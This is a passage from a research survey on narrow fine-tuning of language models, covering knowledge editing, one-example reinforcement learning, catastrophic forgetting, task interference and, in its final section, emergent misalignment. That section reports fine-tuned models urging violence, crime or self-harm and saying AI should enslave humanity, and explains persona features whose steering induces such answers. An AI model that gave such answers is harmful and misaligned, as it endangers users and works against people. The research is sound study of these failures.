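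Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, reply that an edit need not disturb stored facts at all, if it changes W only in directions that those facts do not use. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and find the directions in which these keys have almost no extent. A projection matrix P keeps only those directions, so that PK₀ = 0. For any weight change Δ, then:

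(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The outputs for all the sampled facts stay the same however large the change is. With K₁ for the keys of the new facts, V₁ for their intended values and Kₚ for the keys of earlier edits, AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term makes the edited model produce the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits. If all the sampled keys in the two-entry example lay along (1, 0), AlphaEdit would leave that key's output unchanged. Applying the same correction to (1, 1) in full would then change the output for (0, 1) by the full correction too.

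The method worked much better than earlier ones. After 2,000 edits, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 favoured the new answer on 98.9% of edited questions and 94.2% of paraphrases, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Its scores on six general language tests stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits.

The score for neighbouring facts on CounterFact still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, though it fell further, to 51.6%, with MEMIT. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only the sampled keys, which may not include the neighbours of an edited fact. The protection is also approximate in practice. Keys for 100,000 facts usually extend at least slightly in every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is no more than 0.01.

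In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiment and got almost the same scores for edited questions, paraphrases and neighbours. They then continued to 10,000 edits. Llama 3 kept most of its general ability for the first 5,000 or so, but by the end its score on the MMLU knowledge test had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on yes/no reading questions from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

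Their claim that the edits themselves start to fail after around 5,000 is less secure. At that point the success rate was 48% or 49% in all four models, about what a random choice between the old and new answers would give. But in GPT-J it was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. Another 5,000 edits are unlikely to repair a broken model, so the evaluation may contain an error, as Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge.

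Among the other models, AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% success and only a 4-point loss on neighbours, but poorly on Gemma-2 and Phi-3. In Gemma-2, a normalisation step after the feed-forward block may rescale the edit and break the method's assumptions. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence, because the model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability even before editing, which suggests a problem with the test.

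Suresh and Hariharan's most worrying observation for everyday use is that the edited models wrote incoherent text. The text-generation software caused part of the problem, but replacing it fixed only the unedited models' output. The researchers could not tell whether editing or a remaining software fault was to blame. The main editing scores compare probabilities, not generated text, so they would not reveal such damage.

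### Reinforcement learning on one maths problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, also trained a model on a single item, but they rewarded it for reaching the right answer instead of giving it one to imitate. They repeated one maths problem 128 times to fill a batch, and had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model trained for mathematics, write eight solutions to each copy. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the stored answer, and 0 otherwise.

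The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group of eight:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, with an advantage of 1.7, and the wrong ones less likely, with an advantage of −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. Two other terms in the loss keep the model close to its original behaviour and encourage varied attempts.

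Training on the best single problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six maths benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost identical results (73.6% and 35.9%). On a set of easy school science questions, training on the single problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on all 1,209 lowered it to 42.2%.

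Wang and colleagues chose their best problems after a preliminary run on all 1,209, so finding them took much more than one example. But training on almost any single problem they tried raised the model's MATH500 score by 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems on which the model hardly ever earned a reward. Training on a geometry problem could also improve the model's algebra.

The model was solving the training problem on nearly every attempt before step 100, yet its scores on other problems kept improving for well over a thousand steps. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, its solutions to one training problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct working, but its solutions to other problems were still readable and accurate.

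*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked even better.

### How much the one problem taught

A model can gain many points on a maths benchmark by learning to present its answers as the grader expects. Wang and colleagues gave no reward for format, but a correct answer that the grader couldn't read would earn nothing, so training could still correct the format. They found that better formatting may account for most of the improvement from training on some problems, and that it explains a large part of the gain from training on the full set. Training on a few problems, including one about wind pressure on a sail, produced gains beyond those from formatting.

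In another control, they trained the model only to vary its output more, with no reward for correct answers. Its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 points from training on the best single problem. The two kinds of training may have changed different things, but the comparison makes it unlikely that one problem taught the model much new mathematics. The model seems to have already had most of this ability but was not using it.

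The benchmark scores may also slightly overstate the method's benefit. For the science comparison, at least, Wang and colleagues selected the version of each model with the best average on the six maths benchmarks. Choosing a version by its test results favours versions that scored well by chance, though chance could hardly account for a gain of 37.6 points. They also saw large gains in other models, including a general-purpose one from Meta's Llama family, so the effect is not specific to Qwen's maths models.

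### Supplied answers and scored attempts

Editing and reinforcement learning may have different effects because an edit inserts an answer, while reinforcement learning strengthens a procedure the model already has. ROME searches directly for a value that makes the model output the new answer, without requiring the model to derive it. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model produces, and the steps in those solutions may also help with other problems.

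The sail problem fits this account. The pressure varies with the area of the sail and the cube of the wind speed, and the model has to find the wind speed at which the pressure on a larger sail reaches a given value. Before training, it usually got every step right except the last, which was taking the cube root of 2,048, so it mostly practised a method it already knew. Training on problems that the model could almost never solve failed, which also fits this account, because those problems produced no good attempts for training to strengthen.

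But the same problem shows that the division is too neat, because a reward can also teach a model a specific answer. The cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7, but the stored answer was 12.8. The untrained model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. If the grader accepted only 12.8, the training taught the model a slightly wrong answer to this problem while improving its answers to hundreds of others.

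The studies also differ in subject matter. Maths problems share methods, so practice on one can help with another. A model has to memorise who Prince's siblings are, and it could not work out that he has a brother whom the experimenters invented. The maths models could also write up to 3,072 tokens before answering, while the edited models mostly had to complete a short sentence. Either difference could produce much of the contrast, even if both groups had used the same training method.

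Training on supplied answers can still improve a model's answers to other questions. Conde and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct letter counts for thousands of words, and it improved on new words and some new letters. A long list of answers can favour learning a general method over memorising each answer, but a single answer does not. Similarly, the toy counter's five words did not determine one of its weights.

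To separate the effect of the method from that of the subject matter, researchers would have to apply each method to the same question. Using one model and one word, they could compare a ROME edit, fine-tuning on the count alone, fine-tuning on a letter-by-letter count, and reinforcement learning that lets the model write out its steps before answering. If fine-tuning on the letter-by-letter count helped with other words as much as reinforcement learning did, that would suggest that practising the steps matters more than whether the answer came from the training data or the model itself.

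### A fix for "strawberry" alone

If a developer used ROME to write "three" into a model as the number of r's in "strawberry", the editing results suggest that the model would answer that question correctly in most wordings. It might also say "three" when asked for the number of b's in "strawberry", because the edit attaches the new value to the subject. The model would probably count the r's in "cranberry" no better than before. It could still answer "three" correctly by accident, because ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject, and "strawberry" and "cranberry" may end in the same token. If "blueberry" also ends in that token, the model could wrongly answer "three" for it, though it has two r's.

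A single edit would be unlikely to break the model, although "strawberry" at the start of a prompt resembles the common one-word subjects whose edits caused GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to collapse. AlphaEdit would better protect the facts in its sample, but it would not improve letter counting for other words.

Judging from its effect on neighbouring facts, ordinary fine-tuning on the bare answer would be more likely to make the model answer "three" for other words too.

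With reinforcement learning, the outcome would depend on how the model reaches its right answers. Suppose the model answers directly in half of its attempts and is right 30% of the time, and in the other half it spells out the word first and is right 95% of the time. The average reward is 0.625, so spelled-out attempts usually score above average and direct ones usually score below it. Training would then make the model spell words out more often, which should also help with "cranberry" and "seventeen".

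A model may already have memorised the letter count for "strawberry". If it is right 95% of the time both when it spells the word out and when it answers directly, the reward won't favour spelling. If every attempt is right, the model learns nothing from the reward. A developer who wanted to improve counting with just one word would do better to choose an obscure word that the model gets right only when it writes out the letters.

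## Losing other abilities after narrow fine-tuning

Most single edits leave a model's general abilities intact, but a fine-tuning run takes many steps in similar directions and can do more damage. Researchers first measured this kind of damage in the 1980s, in networks much smaller than a language model.

### Two sets of sums

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they started with the 17 sums that contain a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once the network had learned these thoroughly, they trained it only on the 17 sums that contain a two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new training, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by round 15. At first, the new training disrupted even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both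 sets.

McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference because people forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs slowly, but a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task forgot them abruptly. When the old and new pairs were mixed in training, the network learned both, so it had enough capacity for both lists and failed only when it learned one after the other.

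French attributes the forgetting to shared weights, because different inputs activate many of the same internal units. When he trained networks to use fewer units for each input, they forgot much less, as long as they did not have too many patterns to learn. But such networks can be worse at handling new inputs and telling inputs apart, which fits the trade-off that Riemer and colleagues describe.

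The same review reports that McRae and Hetherington avoided catastrophic interference by first training a network on a random sample from a domain with regular structure. Later learning in that domain did not disrupt earlier learning because new items resembled those the network had already learned. Language models have a great deal of such training before fine-tuning, so they should forget less than the addition network did. On average they do, but some still lose nearly all of an ability.

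### Components that two tasks share

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap predicts harm in language models. They fine-tuned four models on one dataset at a time. The six datasets covered three kinds of task: judging whether a review is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They tested each fine-tuned version on the four datasets of a different kind, which gave 24 task pairs per model.

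To find the components that a task relies on, they used edge attribution patching. The method treats a model as a web of attention heads, feed-forward blocks and other parts. An edge is the route by which the output of one part, u, enters the input of another, v. Testing every edge by ordinary activation patching would take a separate run for each, so this method estimates their importance from gradients:

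1. Run the model on a normal input, such as "a sometimes tedious film", and take the score of the right answer minus the score of the strongest wrong one.
2. Run it on a corrupted copy, with a mask in place of the word that matters most for the task (here "tedious").
3. For each edge, work out how far corrupting u changes the input to v, and multiply that change by the gradient of the score with respect to v's input.

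importance of u→v = |average over examples of (gradient at v) · (change in v's input)|

For example, if the corruption lowers one number entering v by 2, and the score rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in that number, the number contributes 0.6 to the edge's importance. The researchers kept the 400 most important edges for each task and counted how many of them two tasks shared.

The gradient gives only an approximation, so Li and colleagues checked it by patching the selected edges with signals from the corrupted runs. This reduced performance by 79% to 86%. Patching 400 randomly chosen edges also reduced it severely, by 44% to 67%, but the method does find edges that matter more than most.

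Training on one kind of task generally made the models worse at the others. Li and colleagues report that performance dropped more when the two tasks shared more of their important components, and they found this positive correlation in all four models.

Their detailed results support this for only two of the models. Calculated from their table of the 24 pairs, the rank correlation between overlap and loss is about 0.6 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B, but about 0 for GPT-2 Small and −0.2 for Llama-2-7B. (The table prints these changes without signs, and the calculation treats them all as losses.) With 24 pairs, chance could easily produce a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4. The claim that overlap predicts harm is therefore shaky, especially for the largest model, Llama-2-7B.

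Li and colleagues also froze the components that two tasks shared, fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task, and tested it on the second. In all nine combinations they report, the score on the second task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changes to the shared components caused part of the loss. But they don't report results from freezing the same number of randomly chosen components, and freezing any large part of a model leaves fewer weights to change. They also don't say how well the partly frozen models learned the first task, and a model that learned less would probably forget less.

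The freezing test covered only two models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The largest model in the whole study had 7 billion parameters and the newest came out in 2024, so the results may not hold for current systems.

It also seems normal for different tasks to share parts of a model. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 tasks in two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. For each task, most of the active neurons and weights were also active for other tasks. The researchers then added eight small expert modules and had each task use four. The tasks still shared experts, but with so few experts they could hardly have avoided it. If nearly every pair of tasks shares components, a developer needs to know more than the amount of sharing to predict when training on one task will harm another.

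### Help in one direction, harm in the other

A measure of overlap between tasks A and B is the same in both directions, but training on A often affects B differently than training on B affects A. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, studied this with eight types of exercise that a language model had generated from 110 neuroscience papers. The types included definitions, multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and critiques of a study's methods. Since all eight came from the same papers, they differed mainly in what the model being trained had to do.

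Each training run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among some of the types. The researchers tested the model on types that they had left out of the mixture, and fitted a simple formula to the results:

accuracy on target T = μ + sum of β(S→T) over the types S in the mixture

Here μ is a constant and β(S→T) is the effect of including type S. Siboni and Rostami subtract the average effect for each target and call the result the transfer map. Each entry is the change in the target's accuracy when one type replaces an average type in the training mixture.

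In Qwen3-32B, training on definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, while training on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2. Of the 28 pairs of types, 14 had clearly different effects in the two directions, and in three of those, training on one type clearly helped the other while the reverse clearly harmed. Training on critiques did the most harm, lowering accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.7 points. As a result, training on all seven other types raised multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%. Leaving out critiques and two other types raised it to 34%.

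A negative entry means that one training mixture worked less well than another. This is different from forgetting, because a model could score higher after fine-tuning than before even if one type in its mixture had a strongly negative effect.

The map was fairly stable across models. Siboni and Rostami fitted it separately for four smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the results correlated with the 32-billion-parameter map at 0.76 to 0.92. The correlation with a 24-billion-parameter model from another family, Mistral, was 0.88. The map was much less stable across text collections. When they repeated the procedure with abstracts on cancer immunotherapy, the new map correlated with the two neuroscience maps at only 0.28 to 0.55. That collection also supplied less training data and about a tenth as many test items, so the change of subject may not explain the lower correlations.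 A developer could reasonably use a small model to find out which exercises will interfere in a large one, but would have to measure again for a new collection of texts.

These asymmetries, like the uneven transfer between letters in GPT-4o, don't contradict the dot-product rule, because they can build up over a whole training run. For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Task A works best when the weight is 1, and task B works best when it is 3. Let each task's loss be half the squared distance from its best value. Both tasks at first push the weight up, so a small first step on either one helps the other. Training on A to the end moves the weight to 1, which helps B by cutting its loss from 4.5 to 2. Training on B to the end instead moves the weight to 3, which harms A by raising its loss from 0.5 to 2.

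Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, found asymmetries on a broader set of tests. They took four benchmarks, each in the same 11 languages, and nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on one benchmark in one language and tested it on all the other combinations. The average change was a gain of 0.89 points, and 59.7% of the scores rose. They counted a fall of at least one point as harm:

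| What changed between training and test | Average change (points) | Scores that rose | Scores harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | +1.25 | 66.4% | 7.1% |
| Task only | +0.81 | 56.9% | 11.4% |
| Both | +0.78 | 57.7% | 9.5% |

Training on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, improved the other benchmarks most, but TruthfulQA was also the benchmark most easily harmed by training on the others. Training in other languages helped Spanish more than training in Spanish helped them, while the opposite was true for Hindi and Bengali.

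These effects are much milder than those Li and colleagues report, probably because the two groups trained and tested their models differently. Dymkiewicz and colleagues began with models already tuned to follow instructions, trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and kept the version of each model that did best on validation data. Their four benchmarks also all exist in multiple-choice form, so the answers probably have similar formats. Li and colleagues changed all the weights and moved between tasks whose answers look nothing alike.

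### The same training in two models

Whether two tasks help or harm each other can also depend on the model. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*, fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B, on the same data. They used 2,000 examples of either school maths, code or general conversation, and tried adding trainable weights to six different selections of each model's parts. The table gives the range of scores on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, over the six selections:

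| Trained on | Qwen3.5-0.8B (29.7% before) | Falcon-H1-0.5B (38.3% before) |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.8% to 39.8% | 46.9% to 55.5% |
| Code | 7.8% to 22.7% | 32.0% to 39.1% |
| General conversation | 13.7% to 25.8% | 43.0% to 49.2% |

Training on conversation lowered Qwen's score on school maths by up to 16.0 points and raised Falcon's by up to 10.9. Neither model's scores on the tests of knowledge, science or common sense changed by more than 4.3 points, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the large changes in maths.

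Borobia and colleagues attribute the contrast to the models' designs. Both models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which process the text in order and keep a running summary. In Qwen the two kinds of layer alternate, so a change in one alters the input to the next, while in Falcon they process the same input in parallel. This difference could explain the contrast, but the study has only one model of each design, and the two come from different developers. The scores come from single training runs and 128 to 256 maths problems, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points. Qwen's largest losses are well above that. Falcon's gains are less certain, although they appeared with all six selections.

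The oddest result, in the first row of the table, is that training Qwen on school maths lowered its score on school maths with three of the six selections. Adapting only the attention layers raised the score by 10.2 points and adapting only the feed-forward blocks raised it by 8.6, but adapting both lowered it by 14.8. A conflict between two tasks cannot explain this, because the training task and the test were the same.

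### Why sharing can help or harm

Training on one task can affect another only through the weights they share. A measure of how much two tasks' weights overlap should therefore indicate how strongly the tasks affect each other, but not whether the effect is helpful or harmful.

Li and colleagues also tested models on a second dataset of the same kind as the training data. In Llama-3.2-1B, two datasets of the same kind shared 30% to 41% of their important edges, not much more than the 20% to 35% for datasets of different kinds. Yet across the four models, training on one dataset improved the score on the other dataset of its kind in 23 of 24 cases. Something other than the amount of overlap must therefore have determined whether scores rose or fell.

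Interference between tasks may depend on whether they need different outputs from the same components. This fits the early experiments well, since the network had to give a different adjective for "dax" in the second list, and a different total for 2 + 5 than for 1 + 5, although the second number was the same. Wang and colleagues, whose 15 tasks shared most of their active weights, likewise attribute interference to conflicting gradients. Gradients from datasets of the same kind would mostly agree, which would explain why those datasets helped each other.

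The results for Llama-3.2-1B hint that a conflict of this kind may concern only the form of the answer. After training on sentiment, the model's scores on question answering and translation fell by 81% on average, compared with 11% in the 16 other pairs of different tasks. The overlap was almost the same in both groups (29% and 28%). The right answer in the sentiment task is a single label, so a model trained on it might also reply with a label when asked for a French translation. It would then score close to zero however much French it knew. Training on film reviews cut the model's score on one translation dataset by 99%.

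This is a guess, since Li and colleagues do not show what the model wrote, and the results from the other models support it less well. GPT-2 Small lost an average of 44% after sentiment training and 23% after other training, and Qwen2-0.5B lost 55% and 43%. Llama-2-7B lost less after sentiment training (12%) than after other training (16%).

A change in answer style would also help explain why school maths scores changed so much more than other benchmark scores in the adapter study. Maths problems usually require the model to write out a solution, so a change in how it writes can spoil the result. This is less likely on multiple-choice tests. A change in style might also explain how training on correct maths solutions could lower a maths score, if the model picked up the style of the solutions without being able to carry out the steps. Borobia and colleagues do not report what the wrong answers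 looked like, so this too is unconfirmed. The same doubt applies to some of the benchmark losses that Xu and Ma found after training on letters.

Siboni and Rostami checked whether answer style affected their results. Their software marks an open answer as right if it is similar enough to a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini, so a correct answer of an unusual length or form could fail. They repeated the comparison between training on all the other types and training on a selected mixture, using only single-sentence answers. The two largest effects remained, while two others disappeared or reversed. Style therefore seems to account for some of the differences between mixtures, but not the largest ones.

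Limited capacity is a third possible explanation. A network with too few weights might have to overwrite one ability to make room for another. If so, larger models should lose less. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average loss on tasks of a different kind was 47% in Qwen2-0.5B, 34% in Llama-3.2-1B and 15% in Llama-2-7B, which is consistent with this explanation. But the loss was only 30% in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four models. The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model for fewer passes over most of the datasets, which could account for some of its smaller loss.

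The other evidence suggests that limited capacity is not the main cause. Critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.3 to 11.6 points in every model that Siboni and Rostami tested, although the largest Qwen3 model has 53 times as many parameters as the smallest. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found slightly more harm in medium-sized models than in either small or large ones. The 1989 network could learn both lists of word pairs when trained on them together. Capacity may still matter when a developer tries to teach a small model a great deal, but it does not explain well why a few thousand examples cause harm.

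The most plausible account is therefore that sharing determines how strongly training on one task affects another, and that whether it helps or harms depends on whether the tasks need compatible changes, including to the form of the answer. This account doesn't explain everything. Critiques and multi-hop questions both require written answers based on the same papers, and Siboni and Rostami say it is still unclear what makes a type of exercise interfere with others.

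### Erased or unused

A score near zero can mean that the weights no longer contain an ability, or that the model still has the ability but no longer uses it. A short round of training or a better prompt might bring back an unused ability, but the model would have to learn an erased one again.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, introduced a test for this that psychologists had long used on human memory. The researcher trains the network again on the material it seems to have forgotten and measures how much faster it learns the second time:

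savings = 1 − (time to relearn) / (time to learn at first)

If a network first needed 100 rounds to learn its sums and later relearned them in 10, the savings would be 90%, and most of what it had learned must have survived in some form. According to French, networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, but later work also found cases where more had been lost.

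French compares this with an experiment on rats that pressed a lever for food. The rats first learned that food came after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They adjusted back to 40 seconds no faster than they had adjusted to 8, so there was no sign that they had retained the first lesson. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch quickly between them.

Fast relearning does not by itself prove that a network kept the sums it was taught. The network might have lost them but kept some general knowledge of addition, which would help it learn any sums quickly. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare it with a network that had the same other training but never saw those sums.

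The evidence is thinner for language models. In a 2024 study that Li and colleagues cite, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial tasks and examined them with probes and by removing parts of the network. They argued that fine-tuning adds only a light wrapper around the abilities a model already had. If that holds for real tasks, a model still has much of what it appears to forget.

Li and colleagues' results are compatible with this. When they compared their models' internal states before and after fine-tuning, they found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They conclude that fine-tuning does not change a model's core abilities, but their evidence does not fully support this. They measured how similar the states were, and how well each layer's state predicted the right answer on the task they had trained. They did not test whether the layers still contained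 what the model would need for the tasks it had become worse at.

Datta and colleagues probed models for letter counts and showed that a model can hold information its answers don't reflect. But those models had answered poorly from the start, rather than getting worse through narrow training.

The Llama model whose translation score fell by 99% would be a good case to examine. If a few example translations in the prompt restored its score, the sentiment training had mainly changed how it responds. If the examples didn't help, but the model relearned to translate from a few dozen sentences, much faster than a model that had never been able to translate, its weights still held most of the ability even though prompting couldn't bring it out. Slow relearning would suggest that the sentiment training had destroyed the ability.

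## Narrow training that changes behaviour in unrelated settings

Narrow training can change how a model behaves even when its abilities stay mostly intact. When OpenAI rewarded a model for playful language, it mentioned goblins too often as a side effect. Other researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then recommended violence in response to unrelated questions.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

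Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese press summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning ones harmful or hostile to people, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. One answer was that AI should enslave humanity. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention others that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. Betley and colleagues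 call the effect emergent misalignment and also found it in Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The 20% rate comes from eight questions the researchers selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The 6% rate is probably the better guide to how far the change spreads.

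As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on nearly identical insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so learning to write insecure code can't have been enough to cause it. The two training sets differed in whether the answer would harm someone who had not asked for flawed code.

Nadaf repeated this comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and got a different result. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Each figure comes from 400 answers to only eight questions, so the difference between the two groups may be noise, but training on the teaching version clearly did not prevent misaligned answers in this model.

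A more sensitive measurement did favour the original finding. Nadaf estimated how much the first Adam step of each training run would change a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, by taking the dot product of the step with the margin's gradient. In 69% of 75 prompt groups, the step on insecure code raised the margin more than the step on the teaching version. However, relative to its size, a first step on ordinary chat data raised the margin more than either. A developer therefore can't identify dangerous datasets from the first step alone.

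### Features for a malicious speaker

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that the same kind of speaker would produce both bad code and violent advice, although the tasks have little in common. The researchers, at OpenAI, first showed that the effect isn't specific to code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

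To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each internal state of the model as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a very large set. Each direction is a candidate feature, in the sense that Elhage and colleagues use the word. The search had four steps:

1. Run GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and find the features whose average activity rose most. The researchers kept 1,000 of about 2.1 million.
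2. Add each of these features to the original model's internal states while it answers, and check whether it becomes misaligned.
3. Subtract the feature in the misaligned models, and check whether they recover. In both directions, the researchers limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. Read the texts in which the feature is most active, to work out what it represents.

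Of the ten features that passed, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others were related to sarcasm.

In the mechanism proposed from these results, a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Training on bad medical advice strengthens a feature for a malicious speaker, because that feature makes such advice more probable. The feature also makes threats and criminal suggestions more probable, even though the medical examples contained neither.

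The researchers had selected the ten features for their power to cause misalignment, so the success of steering with them is partly a result of that selection. Stronger evidence is that the toxic persona became more active after training on wrong answers in every area they examined, and that its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The toxic persona doesn't explain everything, since adding it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors.

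Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and retrieved stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, with instructions describing the speaker as reckless in one run and careful in the other, and derived a small set of directions from the differences between the model's internal states. Removing these persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions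 to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

### Why training reaches the general change

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and remain unchanged everywhere else. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that training reaches this narrow solution less easily than the general one, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues had to add a KL divergence term to the loss to avoid broad misalignment.

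A KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In one common form, it is

KL = sum over answers y of p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

where p is the original model's probability for an answer and q is the new model's. If the original gave a safe answer 90% and a harmful one 10%, and the new model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. Applied to questions outside medicine, such a penalty would let the medical answers change and hold the others in place.

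An invented example shows why training might need this help. Suppose two weights affect how bad a model's advice is. The weight g belongs to a general feature for careless speakers, which is already strong in the model, and m responds only to medical questions:

- badness of medical advice = 3g + m
- badness of car advice = 3g

Both weights start at zero, and a developer trains the medical score up to 1. The gradient is always three times as large for g as for m, so the weights end at g = 0.3 and m = 0.1. The medical score is then 1, and the score for car advice has risen to 0.9, although none of the training examples were about cars. The narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 1, fits the training data equally well, but the weights would have to move about three times as far to reach it. If the developer also penalises any change in the car score, only the narrow solution raises the medical score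 to 1 without incurring the penalty.

The result depends on the general feature's initial strength. If both formulas used g instead of 3g, car advice would reach only 0.5. Models with different features could therefore behave very differently after training on the same data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution without a penalty by varying the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs in which the model fitted the training data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, although a schedule they didn't try might still work.

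In letter counting, the same preference could strengthen either a general way of counting or a general habit of answering "three", whichever is already stronger in the model.

### Low rates and incoherent answers

Most studies use another language model as a judge to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A single rate is therefore hard to interpret, but a difference between two models is more trustworthy if the same judge scored both.

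Domingues and colleagues made comparisons of that kind. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment, and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

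If a model deceived in 60% of answers before training and 76% after, the shift is 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4. A shift of 1 would mean that every answer showed the behaviour. These are averages over the 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points:

| Model | Overall shift | Shift in deception | Change in coherent answers | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
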